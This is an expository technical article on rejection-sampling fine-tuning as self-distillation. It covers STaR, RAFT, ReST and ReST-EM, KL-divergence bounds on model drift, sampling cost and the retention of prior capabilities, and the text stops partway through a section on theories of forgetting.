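# Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning as Self-Distillation: Generation Cost and the Retention of Prior Capabilities

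## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on its own successful answers. The model writes several answers to each question in a training set, a checker or scoring model picks the good ones, and the model then trains on those. Researchers have used it for mathematics, programming, translation and chat. RFT also stands for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a different procedure.

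Interest in RFT comes partly from the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a finished model on something new damages what it could do before. This damage can outweigh the benefit. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on answers that a larger Llama model had written to general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on that kind of question rose by 11.1 percentage points, but average accuracy on the other tasks they tracked, which included arithmetic, instruction following and safety, fell by 38.5 points.

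*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists drawbacks of the standard remedies: replaying old training data requires having that data, penalties on changing the model add storage and computation, and changes to the architecture often need special components for each task. Another approach is to sample the training text from the model itself. The model already had a fair chance of writing such text, so learning from it may disturb the model less. However, generating each answer takes computation, and many of the answers fail the check and are discarded.

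### Policies, rewards and distances

One arithmetic question can illustrate most of the terms. If three pencils cost 45 cents, how much do seven cost? The correct answer is 105 cents.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a distribution over answers is called a policy. A weak policy might answer 105 a quarter of the time, 315 (seven times 45) another quarter, and give other wrong answers the rest of the time. Sampling divides each token's raw score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring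 one is chosen 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 81% at temperature 0.7.

A reward is a number attached to an answer. For the pencil problem, it can be 1 if the final number is 105 and 0 otherwise. A chat reply has no answer key, so its reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of replies.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model supplies a target answer, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log π(y | x), for that target. The loss is 4.6 if the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Reinforcement learning needs no target answer. The model samples answers to the pencil question, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers per prompt and compares each answer's score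 with the group's average, so low-scoring answers also contribute to the update.

Data are on-policy when the current model generated them. A textbook's solution is off-policy, and so is one the model itself wrote a thousand training steps ago. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call samples from an earlier version of the model stale, and point out that scoring them again does not make them on-policy.

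Assessing forgetting requires two measurements. Chen and colleagues define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the task being trained, and the drop as the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks. If training on word problems raises a model's accuracy on them from 40% to 60% and lowers its average accuracy on the other tasks from 70% to 65%, the gain is 20 points and the drop is 5. The general term for the gain is acquisition, and retention refers to how much of the model's other abilities remains.

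The last term is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, in units called nats:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. If the starting model gives each of two possible answers half the time and the trained model gives one of them 90% of the time, KL(trained ‖ start) is about 0.37 nats and KL(start ‖ trained) is about 0.51. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. Chen and colleagues report that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

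### The procedure

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which used grade-school word problems. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a closely related method to Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*, using competition mathematics and introductory programming exercises. Together, the two methods include all the usual steps.

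1. Collect prompts that come with some means of checking an answer, such as a known final number or a set of tests for a program. Singh and colleagues had 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming ones.
2. Sample k answers to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues drew up to 100 at temperature 0.7. Singh and colleagues used the same temperature and drew 32 per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem.
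3. Filter. Yuan and colleagues threw out every solution with a wrong final number, and also those in which a Python check caught a wrong calculation along the way.
4. Remove near-duplicates. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They counted 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different, on the view that a model benefits from seeing that the order can change.
5. Cap the number of answers per prompt. Without a cap, easy problems flood the training set, because the model solves them again and again. Singh and colleagues allowed ten.
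6. Train on what remains with the cross-entropy loss, counting only the tokens of the answer and treating the prompt as context.

If D is the set of surviving prompt-answer pairs, the loss in the last step is

L = −Σ log π(y | x), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D.

This is the SFT loss. RFT and SFT differ only in where the answers come from.

With k = 8, the sampled answers to the pencil question might end in 315, 105, 95, 135, 105, 315, 90 and 115. The two that end in 105 pass the filter, so the estimated acceptance rate p, the probability that one sampled answer passes, is 2/8, or 0.25. The problem counts as solved under pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight samples is correct, even though a single try succeeds only a quarter of the time. One of the correct solutions divides 45 by 3 and multiplies by 7. The other prices six pencils at 90 cents and adds 15. Their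 equations differ, so neither is removed as a duplicate, and two solutions are well under the cap.

Say the division solution runs to 20 tokens, to which the model gave a typical probability of 0.8 each, and the other to 25 tokens at 0.7. The prompt's contribution to the loss is

−20 ln 0.8 − 25 ln 0.7 ≈ 4.46 + 8.92 = 13.38 nats,

or about 0.30 per token. The less expected solution supplies two thirds of it. A training step raises the probability of both solutions. The six wrong answers appear nowhere in the sum, and they lose ground mainly because probabilities have to add up to 1.

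GRPO would use all eight answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for weighting them, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. RFT's weights are 1 and 0, so it is equivalent to a basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning when the samples come from the current model.

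In the example, eight generated answers yielded two for training, or four generated for each one kept. In general, the average is 1/p, where p is the probability that a generated answer is correct. A prompt with no correct samples takes as much computation as any other but adds no training data.

### STaR and the problems a model cannot solve

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known version of the loop for language models. It aimed to teach a model to write out its reasoning without a large stock of human-written reasoning to copy. Zelikman and colleagues adapted expert iteration, a 2017 technique in which a fast learner imitates the results of a slower search and is then used in the next search. Their model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, was given about ten worked examples in its prompt and generated reasoning and an answer for each training question. They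 kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. They drew one answer per question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

The loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. STaR therefore adds a step called rationalization. For each failed question, it puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and has the model write reasoning that leads to that answer. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to produce an argument for it. STaR then deletes the hint and trains the model on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5%, compared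 with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that was trained directly on the answers.

Using a hint causes two problems. When Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which checking the final answer cannot catch. A hinted solution is also only loosely on-policy, because it comes from the model's distribution for a different prompt. Most later versions of RFT dropped rationalization, but several methods from 2026 keep the hint and remove the filter, using a hint-conditioned copy of the model as the teacher.

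### What the filter keeps

When statisticians cannot sample directly from the distribution they want, they can use rejection sampling, which means drawing from an easier distribution and discarding samples that fail a test. For language models, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the current model as the easier distribution, good answers as the target, and a reward model as the test. Lambert also notes that the method has no canonical implementation, and the filter is one of the parts that varies.

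A checker passes or fails each sample, so a prompt can contribute anywhere from none to all of its samples. A reward model gives scores instead, and the natural rule is to keep the best sample for each prompt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) did this for chat replies in *RAFT*. They sampled K replies to each prompt, trained on the one with the highest score, and repeated the process. The acceptance rate is therefore always 1/K, and every prompt yields exactly one training example per round, even if all K replies are poor. But because the method depends only on the ranking of replies to the same prompt, it is unaffected if the reward model gives generally higher scores on some prompts than on others.

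Ranking answers across all prompts, instead of within each prompt, skews the training set towards prompts on which the model was already doing well. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four scored answers each, taking the best answer per prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five answers overall drops the prompt whose best score was 0.6 and adds a second answer, scored 0.7, from the prompt that supplied the 0.9. The cap in the recipe above is meant to limit the same skew.

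Rejection-sampling fine-tuning differs from best-of-n sampling at inference, where a system samples several answers and shows the user the best one. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, and the system has to generate the extra samples for every query.

### Rounds and starting points

In single-round RFT, which Yuan and colleagues used, the model draws all its samples before training starts. In iterated RFT, the updated model draws a new set each round. A single-round dataset is on-policy at the first training step and a little less so at every step after it. Iteration shortens this lag without removing it, and Xiong and colleagues note that RAFT also becomes off-policy whenever it takes several steps on one batch. The lag matters for forgetting, since Chen and colleagues found very different amounts of it in the single-round and iterated versions, which they call Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT.

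Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reduced the sampling needed to train a machine translation model by reusing each batch of samples for several rounds of training. A "Grow" step samples many translations from the current model and scores them with a reward model. Several "Improve" steps then train on that batch. Each keeps only translations above a higher reward threshold than the last (0.7, then 0.8, and so on up to 0.99) and trains the model a little further at a lower learning rate. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step with three more. The second Grow step doubled the number of samples from 16 million to 32 million.

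Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, with a pass/fail reward and one training run per batch. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating which hidden explanations are likely and fitting a model to them. ReST-EM alternates between filtering samples and training on them. They also tested whether repeated rounds improve on one larger round. With PaLM 2-L on competition mathematics, one round with three times the usual number of solutions per problem reached 40.3%, while two ordinary rounds reached 41% and three reached 41.9%. This favours fresh samples from a better model over more samples from the old one, but the evidence is weak because the largest gap is 1.6 points and comes from single runs. On the programming exercises, a second round made the results worse, and they suspected that the model had overfitted to a small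 set of problems.

Iterated methods also differ in which weights each round of training starts from. RAFT and ReST continue from the current model, and ReST keeps its original human translations in the training data so that the model does not drift. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original weights each round, so improvements pass from one round to the next only through the dataset.

| Method | What it keeps | Rounds of sampling | Weights it trains | Other training data |
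|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | The one greedy answer, if correct | Several | Original model | Hinted solutions to failed problems |
| RAFT (2023) | Best of K by reward score | Several | Current model | None |
| RFT (2023) | Each distinct correct solution | One | Pre-trained model | Original human-written solutions |
| ReST (2023) | Answers above a rising threshold | One or two | Current model | Original human translations |
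| ReST-EM (2023) | Up to ten correct answers per problem | Several | Original model | None |

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the base model to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues did so to limit drift from it. Singh and colleagues also compared restarting with continuing training, using a PaLM 2 model for code. The two methods did about equally well on the exercises they trained for, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. So the choice of starting weights can affect performance on other tasks even when it barely changes performance on the training task. HumanEval closely resembles the training exercises, though, so the result is only weak evidence about unrelated skills.

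### The model as its own teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the classical form, as Song and Zheng describe it, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token. If the teacher puts 60% on one token, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, the student trains on all three probabilities. Sequence-level distillation gives the student less information, because the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, which has one token at each position.

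RFT is sequence-level distillation in which the teacher is the model plus a filter. On the pencil question, the model alone is right one time in four, but it is right every time if sampled until an answer passes the filter. The student learns to imitate this slower, better sampler. Dong and colleagues likewise describe RAFT as a model learning from its own best-of-K policy. After training, a single sample provides some of the benefit of repeated sampling, which *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes as amortizing the computation into the model's parameters.

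RFT fits the usual definition of self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* allows the teacher to be the same model, a previous version of it, or the same model with a different input. Iterated RFT with frequent resampling comes close to using the same model, and single-round RFT uses an earlier version. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of code generation, uses the phrase "rejection-sampling self-distillation".

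What the student gains from such a teacher depends heavily on the filter. Suppose a model samples at temperature 1, keeps every answer and trains on them all. At the first step the expected update is zero, because

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The model already fits its own distribution perfectly, so fine-tuning changes it systematically only if the training data differ from what it would normally write. Filtering the samples creates such a difference, and so does changing the sampling settings. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) uses no filter, but still improves code generation by training on samples drawn at a chosen temperature with unlikely tokens cut off.

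That result does not hold everywhere. *Self-Verified Distillation* finds that training on raw outputs can make a model worse, while training on filtered outputs improves it in several domains. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, on long tasks that require many actions. The model's average benchmark score fell to 0.205 after training on its own unfiltered attempts, but rose to 0.421 when the attempts were filtered first.

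In ordinary distillation, the student gets everything from the teacher's weights, whereas in RFT the new information comes from outside both copies of the model, from the answer key, the tests or the human preferences behind the reward model. This information is a judgment of each answer as a whole, and if the judgment is wrong, the model learns the error. For example, a solution to the pencil problem that reaches 105 through two mistakes that cancel out goes into the training set along with the sound ones.

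The teacher in RFT is also limited because a filter can only select from what the model writes, whereas a stronger model can show a student how to solve a problem the student has never solved. Song and Zheng describe on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a teacher supplies its preferred next tokens throughout, including after a mistake. RFT discards the answer containing the mistake, so it doesn't correct the mistake where it occurred.

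Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is not always strictly self-distillation. Yuan and colleagues sampled from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on human solutions, then used the samples to train the pre-trained model it started from, so the teacher and student had different weights. They also pooled samples from several models, which is ordinary distillation on filtered samples.

A stronger teacher can be the better choice when only performance on the new task matters. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S did better at mathematics when trained on correct solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L than when trained on its own correct solutions. They attribute this to the larger model having solved more of the problems, which gave the smaller one more to learn from. The argument for training a model on its own samples is therefore largely that it helps the model retain prior capabilities,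 and this comparison did not measure retention.

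## The mathematics of how far filtering moves a model

The idea that training on a model's own samples protects its earlier abilities starts from the claim that, of all the ways to make a model pass a checker every time, filtering its own answers changes it least. For one prompt and a pass/fail reward, this is a theorem with a short proof. Deriving a claim about forgetting from it is much harder.

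### The nearest distribution that always passes

Fix one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and let R(y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance rate is p = Σ π₀(y)R(y). Sampling until an answer passes amounts to drawing from the filtered distribution

q(y) = π₀(y)R(y) / p.

Filtering sets the probability of every rejected answer to zero and multiplies that of every accepted answer by 1/p, where p is the total probability of the accepted answers. Suppose that on the pencil problem the model finds the unit price by division 15% of the time, prices six pencils and adds one 9% of the time, sets up the proportion 3/45 = 7/x 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Then p is 0.25, and filtering raises the probabilities of the three correct methods to 60%, 36% and 4%, leaving the ratios between them unchanged.

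Lemma 5.1 of Shenfeld and colleagues states that q has the smallest KL divergence from π₀ of any distribution that always passes. To prove it, take any distribution r that puts all its probability on accepted answers. On those answers π₀(y) = p·q(y), so

KL(r ‖ π₀) = Σ r(y) ln [r(y) / (p·q(y))] = KL(r ‖ q) + ln(1/p).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore ln(1/p), reached only when r = q.

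The same equation gives the distance from the starting model to other policies. On the pencil problem, q is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, away. A policy that always divides is 1.90 nats away, and one that always uses the proportion is 4.61 nats away, though all three score 100%. A textbook or another model may supply a solution that the student would almost never write, and the term KL(r ‖ q) measures the extra distance.

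### Drift and sampling cost

If p is the acceptance rate, the average number of draws per accepted answer is 1/p, and the drift is the natural logarithm of that number, ln(1/p). The acceptance rate therefore determines both how far the ideal filtered model moves and how much sampling the move requires.

| Acceptance rate p | Drift KL(q ‖ π₀), in nats | Expected draws per accepted answer | Chance that 32 draws all fail |
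|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | Under one in a billion |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 72.5% |

The number of draws grows much faster than drift as p falls. Moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 doubles the drift but multiplies the draws by ten. If half the prompts in a training set have p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.01, the average drift is 2.65 nats and the average number of draws is 51, with nearly all the draws going to the hard half. Leaving out the hard prompts would reduce both averages, but the model would not learn to solve them. The number of draws measures computation only roughly, since answers differ in length.

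These drift figures are for whole answers, so they are much larger than per-token measurements. The KL divergence of a sequence equals its length times the average divergence per token, an identity that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in its proofs. A drift of 2.30 nats over a 200-token solution is therefore about 0.012 nats per token.

For the best-of-n policy that RAFT imitates, papers for years gave the drift as

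ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression above comes from ranking each answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score below it. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two is ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du, which equals the expression above. It is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the drift can be far smaller. The formula's derivation assumes that no two answers tie, but with a pass/fail checker almost all of them do. In their counterexample, a model gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. Best-of-n then fails only if all n samples fail, and its drift never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The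 formula is nearly exact when all scores differ and each answer's probability is far below 1/n², as is often true of long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of rewards and gave conditions under which it holds with equality.

A checker with a pass rate of p = 1/n needs n draws per kept answer on average and moves the model by ln n nats. Best-of-n uses the same number of draws but moves the model almost one nat less. It is also less selective, since the best of 100 samples falls in the top 1% of the model's answers only 63% of the time, whereas an answer that passed a 1% filter always does.

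### The first training step

A distribution is only a target, and training approaches it one gradient step at a time. On average over fresh samples, the first step on accepted answers moves the parameters in the direction Σ q(y) ∇ln π₀(y). Since π₀∇ln π₀ = ∇π₀,

Σ q(y) ∇ln π₀(y) = (1/p) Σ R(y) ∇π₀(y) = ∇p / p = ∇ln p.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning, follows the gradient of the expected reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward is p, the probability that a sample earns a reward of 1, so REINFORCE follows ∇p. For a single prompt, the REINFORCE and rejection-sampling updates point in the same direction and differ only in length.

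With many prompts, the lengths of their gradients matter. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that REINFORCE raises the average of p, training on accepted answers raises the average of ln p, and GRPO raises the average of something close to the arcsine of √p. Compared with REINFORCE, training on accepted answers multiplies the influence of a prompt with p = 0.5 by 2 and that of a prompt with p = 0.01 by 100. For GRPO, the factors are about 2 and 10.

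Which of these an RFT run follows depends on how it samples and weights accepted answers. If a trainer draws the same number of samples for every prompt and pools all that pass, each prompt contributes answers in proportion to p. This cancels the factor 1/p and leaves the plain policy gradient. Averaging within each prompt, or sampling until every prompt has the same number of successes, gives the gradient of log p instead. Capping the number of accepted answers per prompt gives a result between the two.

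Limiting the number of draws also reduces the weight of hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the successes among N draws optimizes a truncated version of ln p, in which a prompt has weight (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. At p = 0.01 and N = 32, the weight is 27.5 instead of the 100 it would be under the full ln p, because 72.5% of such batches contain no successes. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p, and point out that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them.

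The expected first update on unfiltered samples is zero. Splitting it into its accepted and rejected parts gives

p · (average gradient over accepted answers) + (1 − p) · (average gradient over rejected answers) = 0.

At the first step, moving towards the accepted answers and moving away from the rejected ones give the same update on average, up to scale, so RFT loses no directional information on average by discarding the rejected answers. Subtracting an average reward, as many reinforcement-learning methods do, reduces the noise in this update without changing its expected direction.

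### Why stored samples behave differently

Both results require each step to use samples from the model it updates. Single-round RFT meets this condition only at the first step. By the second step the model has become some other policy π, and the correct policy gradient would weight each stored answer y by π(y)/π₀(y), which RFT does not do.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that when all rewards are 0 or 1, training without the weight minimizes KL(q ‖ π), where q is the filtered distribution of the original model. REINFORCE with fresh samples keeps raising p for as long as the parameters allow. Training on stored samples moves the model only as far as a fixed point, so the model has to generate new samples to go further.

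The expected gradient from unfiltered samples is also zero only while π equals π₀. Once other training has moved the model, training on stored, unfiltered samples lowers KL(π₀ ‖ π) and pulls the model back toward π₀. Le Roux and colleagues show that a negative baseline, which adds a constant to every reward, has exactly this effect. The model therefore learns nothing new from unfiltered samples of π₀, but mixing them into later training could keep it close to π₀.

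A stored dataset is also finite, and the lemma does not cover training on a handful of texts. In the pencil example, the exact wordings of the two solutions the model kept had probabilities of e⁻⁴·⁴⁶ and e⁻⁸·⁹². If the model trained on them until it wrote only those two texts, each half the time, it would end up 6.0 nats from its starting point, whereas the filtered distribution is only 1.39 nats away. Many passes over a few accepted answers can therefore undo the advantage of having sampled them from the model.

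### Repeated filtering as expectation-maximization

Iterated RFT alternates between sampling and fine-tuning, replacing the stored samples after each round, and this can be understood as expectation-maximization. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao et al., 2025) treats the final answer as observed and the reasoning as hidden. The expectation step finds the distribution of reasoning given the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, this is the filtered distribution q, the model's own distribution restricted to reasoning that ends correctly. The maximization step fits the model π to q by minimizing KL(q ‖ π), which is ordinary fine-tuning.

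The lemma gives a short proof that this procedure cannot make the acceptance rate worse. Call the model in round t πₜ, its acceptance rate pₜ and its filtered distribution qₜ. If fine-tuning works at all, the new model fits qₜ at least as well as the old one did:

KL(qₜ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(qₜ ‖ πₜ) = ln(1/pₜ).

By the lemma, every distribution whose samples always pass the filter, including qₜ, lies at least ln(1/pₜ₊₁) from the new model. So ln(1/pₜ₊₁) ≤ ln(1/pₜ), and the acceptance rate has not fallen. With many prompts, this guarantee applies only to the average of ln p over the training set, so the acceptance rate on individual prompts can still fall.

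Yao and colleagues point out several ways that actual methods depart from the exact procedure. Drawing the same number of samples for each prompt over-represents easy prompts, and STaR's greedy decoding does not sample from the model's distribution. Hinted solutions do not come from the filtered distribution either, so the lemma does not guarantee that they stay close to the starting model.

Filtering a second time changes nothing by itself, because every answer drawn from the filtered distribution q already passes. A model that fitted q exactly on every prompt would therefore gain nothing from further rounds. Later rounds help only if the fit was imperfect or if training on some prompts raised the acceptance rate on others. A prompt with acceptance rate p = 0 can enter the training set only through this transfer between prompts.

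A fine-tuned model may be unable to fit the distribution of accepted answers exactly. Suppose a model makes two independent yes/no choices, answering yes with probability 0.6 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and a checker passes any answer with at least one yes. The acceptance rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Among accepted answers, the first choice is yes 83% of the time and the second 42% of the time, but the two are never both no. A model that makes the choices independently cannot represent that connection, so fine-tuning can only match the two frequencies, which raises the acceptance rate to 0.90. Further rounds raise it to 0.97 and then 0.98.

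### From one filtering step to a whole training run

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same alternation to extend their lemma. Their Theorem 5.2 assumes a finite set of answers, a pass/fail reward, a convex family of policies that the model can represent, and "suitable regularity conditions". They conclude that policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among those in the family that always pass.

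Under the conditions in the appendix, the policies must form an exponential family (one whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalization), every policy must give every answer some probability, at least one policy must always pass, and each fit must be exact or have errors whose sum is finite. The second and third conditions conflict, because a policy that gives every answer some probability gives some to the rejected answers and so cannot always pass. The theorem can therefore apply only in the limit, as the probability of the rejected answers shrinks towards zero.

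Even the limit of repeated filtering need not be the nearest policy that always passes. The two-choice model above is an exponential family. Each round of exact filtering and fitting divides both of its probabilities by the acceptance rate, so the first stays twice as large as the second, and they converge to 1 and 0.5. That limit is 0.60 nats from the start, whereas raising the first probability to 1 and leaving the second at 0.3 would also pass every time and is only 0.51 nats away. The second probability rises because answers with a yes on that choice pass more often, even though a yes on the first choice is enough to pass.

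The gap in this example is small, and the trained model ends up near the closest solution. Training therefore tends toward the minimum given by Theorem 5.2 but may not reach it exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, and they present the theorem as an explanation for a bias seen in practice.

### The two directions of KL divergence

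The lemma and the theorem minimize KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the trained policy's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found in their measurements that the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's answers. For the ideal filtered distribution q, this second divergence is infinite whenever the starting model makes any mistakes, because q gives those mistakes zero probability. Taken literally, the predictor therefore implies that the policy the lemma identifies as best would forget the most.

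The same problem affects the "oracle" labels in their digit-recognition simulation, which they define as the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(π₀ ‖ q). This divergence is infinite for every candidate if π₀ gives wrong labels any probability. Dropping the infinite term that all candidates share and minimizing the rest gives the filtered distribution again, which is presumably what they used.

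Real training never removes the rejected answers entirely. Suppose the trained model leaves a probability ε on them and otherwise keeps the starting model's proportions, both among the accepted answers and among the rejected ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the divergence in closed form:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = p ln [p / (1 − ε)] + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p) / ε].

| Acceptance rate before training | Left on rejected answers | KL(π ‖ π₀), in nats | KL(π₀ ‖ π), in nats |
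|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.99 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 4.18 | 2.91 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Cutting failures from 5% to 1% adds at most about a third of a nat to KL(π ‖ π₀), which levels off at ln(1/p). It adds between 0.8 and 1.6 nats to KL(π₀ ‖ π), and each further tenfold cut adds up to 2.3 more, with no upper limit on the total. If KL(π₀ ‖ π) governs forgetting, gaining the last few points of accuracy on the new task risks the most forgetting, and the acceptance rate alone no longer determines the drift. Comparing how much two methods forget is then uninformative unless they reach similar accuracy.

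*Denser ≠ Better* also shows that part of the lemma still holds. Among all policies with the same success rate, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is smallest for the one that keeps the starting model's proportions within the accepted answers and within the rejected ones. Changing the proportions among the accepted answers adds a penalty with weight p, and changing them among the rejected answers adds one with weight 1 − p. The same policy also minimizes KL(π ‖ π₀) at that success rate, by the same decomposition with different weights.

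On the pencil problem, a model that is right 95% of the time and keeps its old proportions has a KL(π₀ ‖ π) of 1.70 nats. If imitation had instead led it to use the proportion method in 98% of its correct answers and each of the others in 1%, the KL would be 2.60 nats. It is less clear whether RFT produces the policy with the lower KL. Its training data have the right proportions among accepted answers but contain no rejected ones, so nothing in the loss keeps the remaining mistakes in their old proportions. On hard prompts, where 1 − p is close to 1, the mistakes carry nearly all the weight in the KL.

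Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty on KL(π ‖ π₀) keeps both sets of proportions. Chen and colleagues give the optimal policy as π₀(y) multiplied by e^(R(y)/β) and rescaled to sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. On the pencil problem, a β of about 0.25 yields 95% accuracy. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered distribution.

Chen and colleagues also use the two directions to compare the model with this target instead of with its starting point. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ π), which heavily penalizes a model for missing any answer that the target gives. Reinforcement learning with the penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ target), which penalizes a model for writing what the target would not. They attribute reinforcement learning's better retention to the second objective. RFT on stored samples minimizes KL(q ‖ π), so by this classification it belongs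 with SFT, even though it uses the model's own answers. Frequent resampling brings it closer to reinforcement learning through the equivalence at the first step, which fits their finding that single-round and iterated RFT forget different amounts.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a mixture of an old and a new behaviour, minimizing KL(π ‖ target) leaves the old behaviour with its correct share of the probability. If the two behaviours are far apart, the training barely disturbs the old one. But these theorems assume a target that already contains the old behaviour, and a checker that scores answers to new prompts doesn't provide one.

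### What closeness on the new task implies elsewhere

The distances so far are all measured on answers to the training prompts, but forgetting happens on other prompts. Theorems that bound forgetting use the drift on those other prompts, not the drift on the new task. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on an old task changes by at most the average of √(2 KL(π ‖ π₀)) over that task's prompts, and *RL Forgets!* proves a similar bound. Under the *TMS* bound, a drift of 0.02 nats on the old task allows its score to fall by up to 20 percentage points, and a drift of 0.5 nats allows a fall of any size.

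In principle, how far a model moves on a new task does not determine how much it forgets. A model that used separate parameters for each prompt could move any distance on a new task without forgetting anything. When tasks share parameters, a small move can cause a lot of forgetting. Suppose a single weight w controls both tasks, and the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) on the new task and 1/(1 + e^(10w − 4)) on the old one. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 improves success on the new task from 50% to 62%, with a KL(π₀ ‖ π) of 0.03 nats on that task, but reduces success on the old task from 98% to 27%.

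Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes, and the lemma does not determine where. Shenfeld and colleagues say that no one yet has a mechanistic explanation of why drift on a new task should disrupt old knowledge. The measured relationship between drift and forgetting is also inconsistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more drift went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, with six data points per comparison. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found very different retention in models that had drifted almost equally far by another measure.

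### Theories that include the old task

Explaining forgetting requires a model of what the tasks share. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, October 2026) represents reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are intermediate states of a solution, with similar states grouped into clusters. Steps within a cluster are routine rewriting, which the starting model already does well, while steps between clusters are conceptual moves, which it rarely makes. To solve a task, the model must reach the right final cluster.

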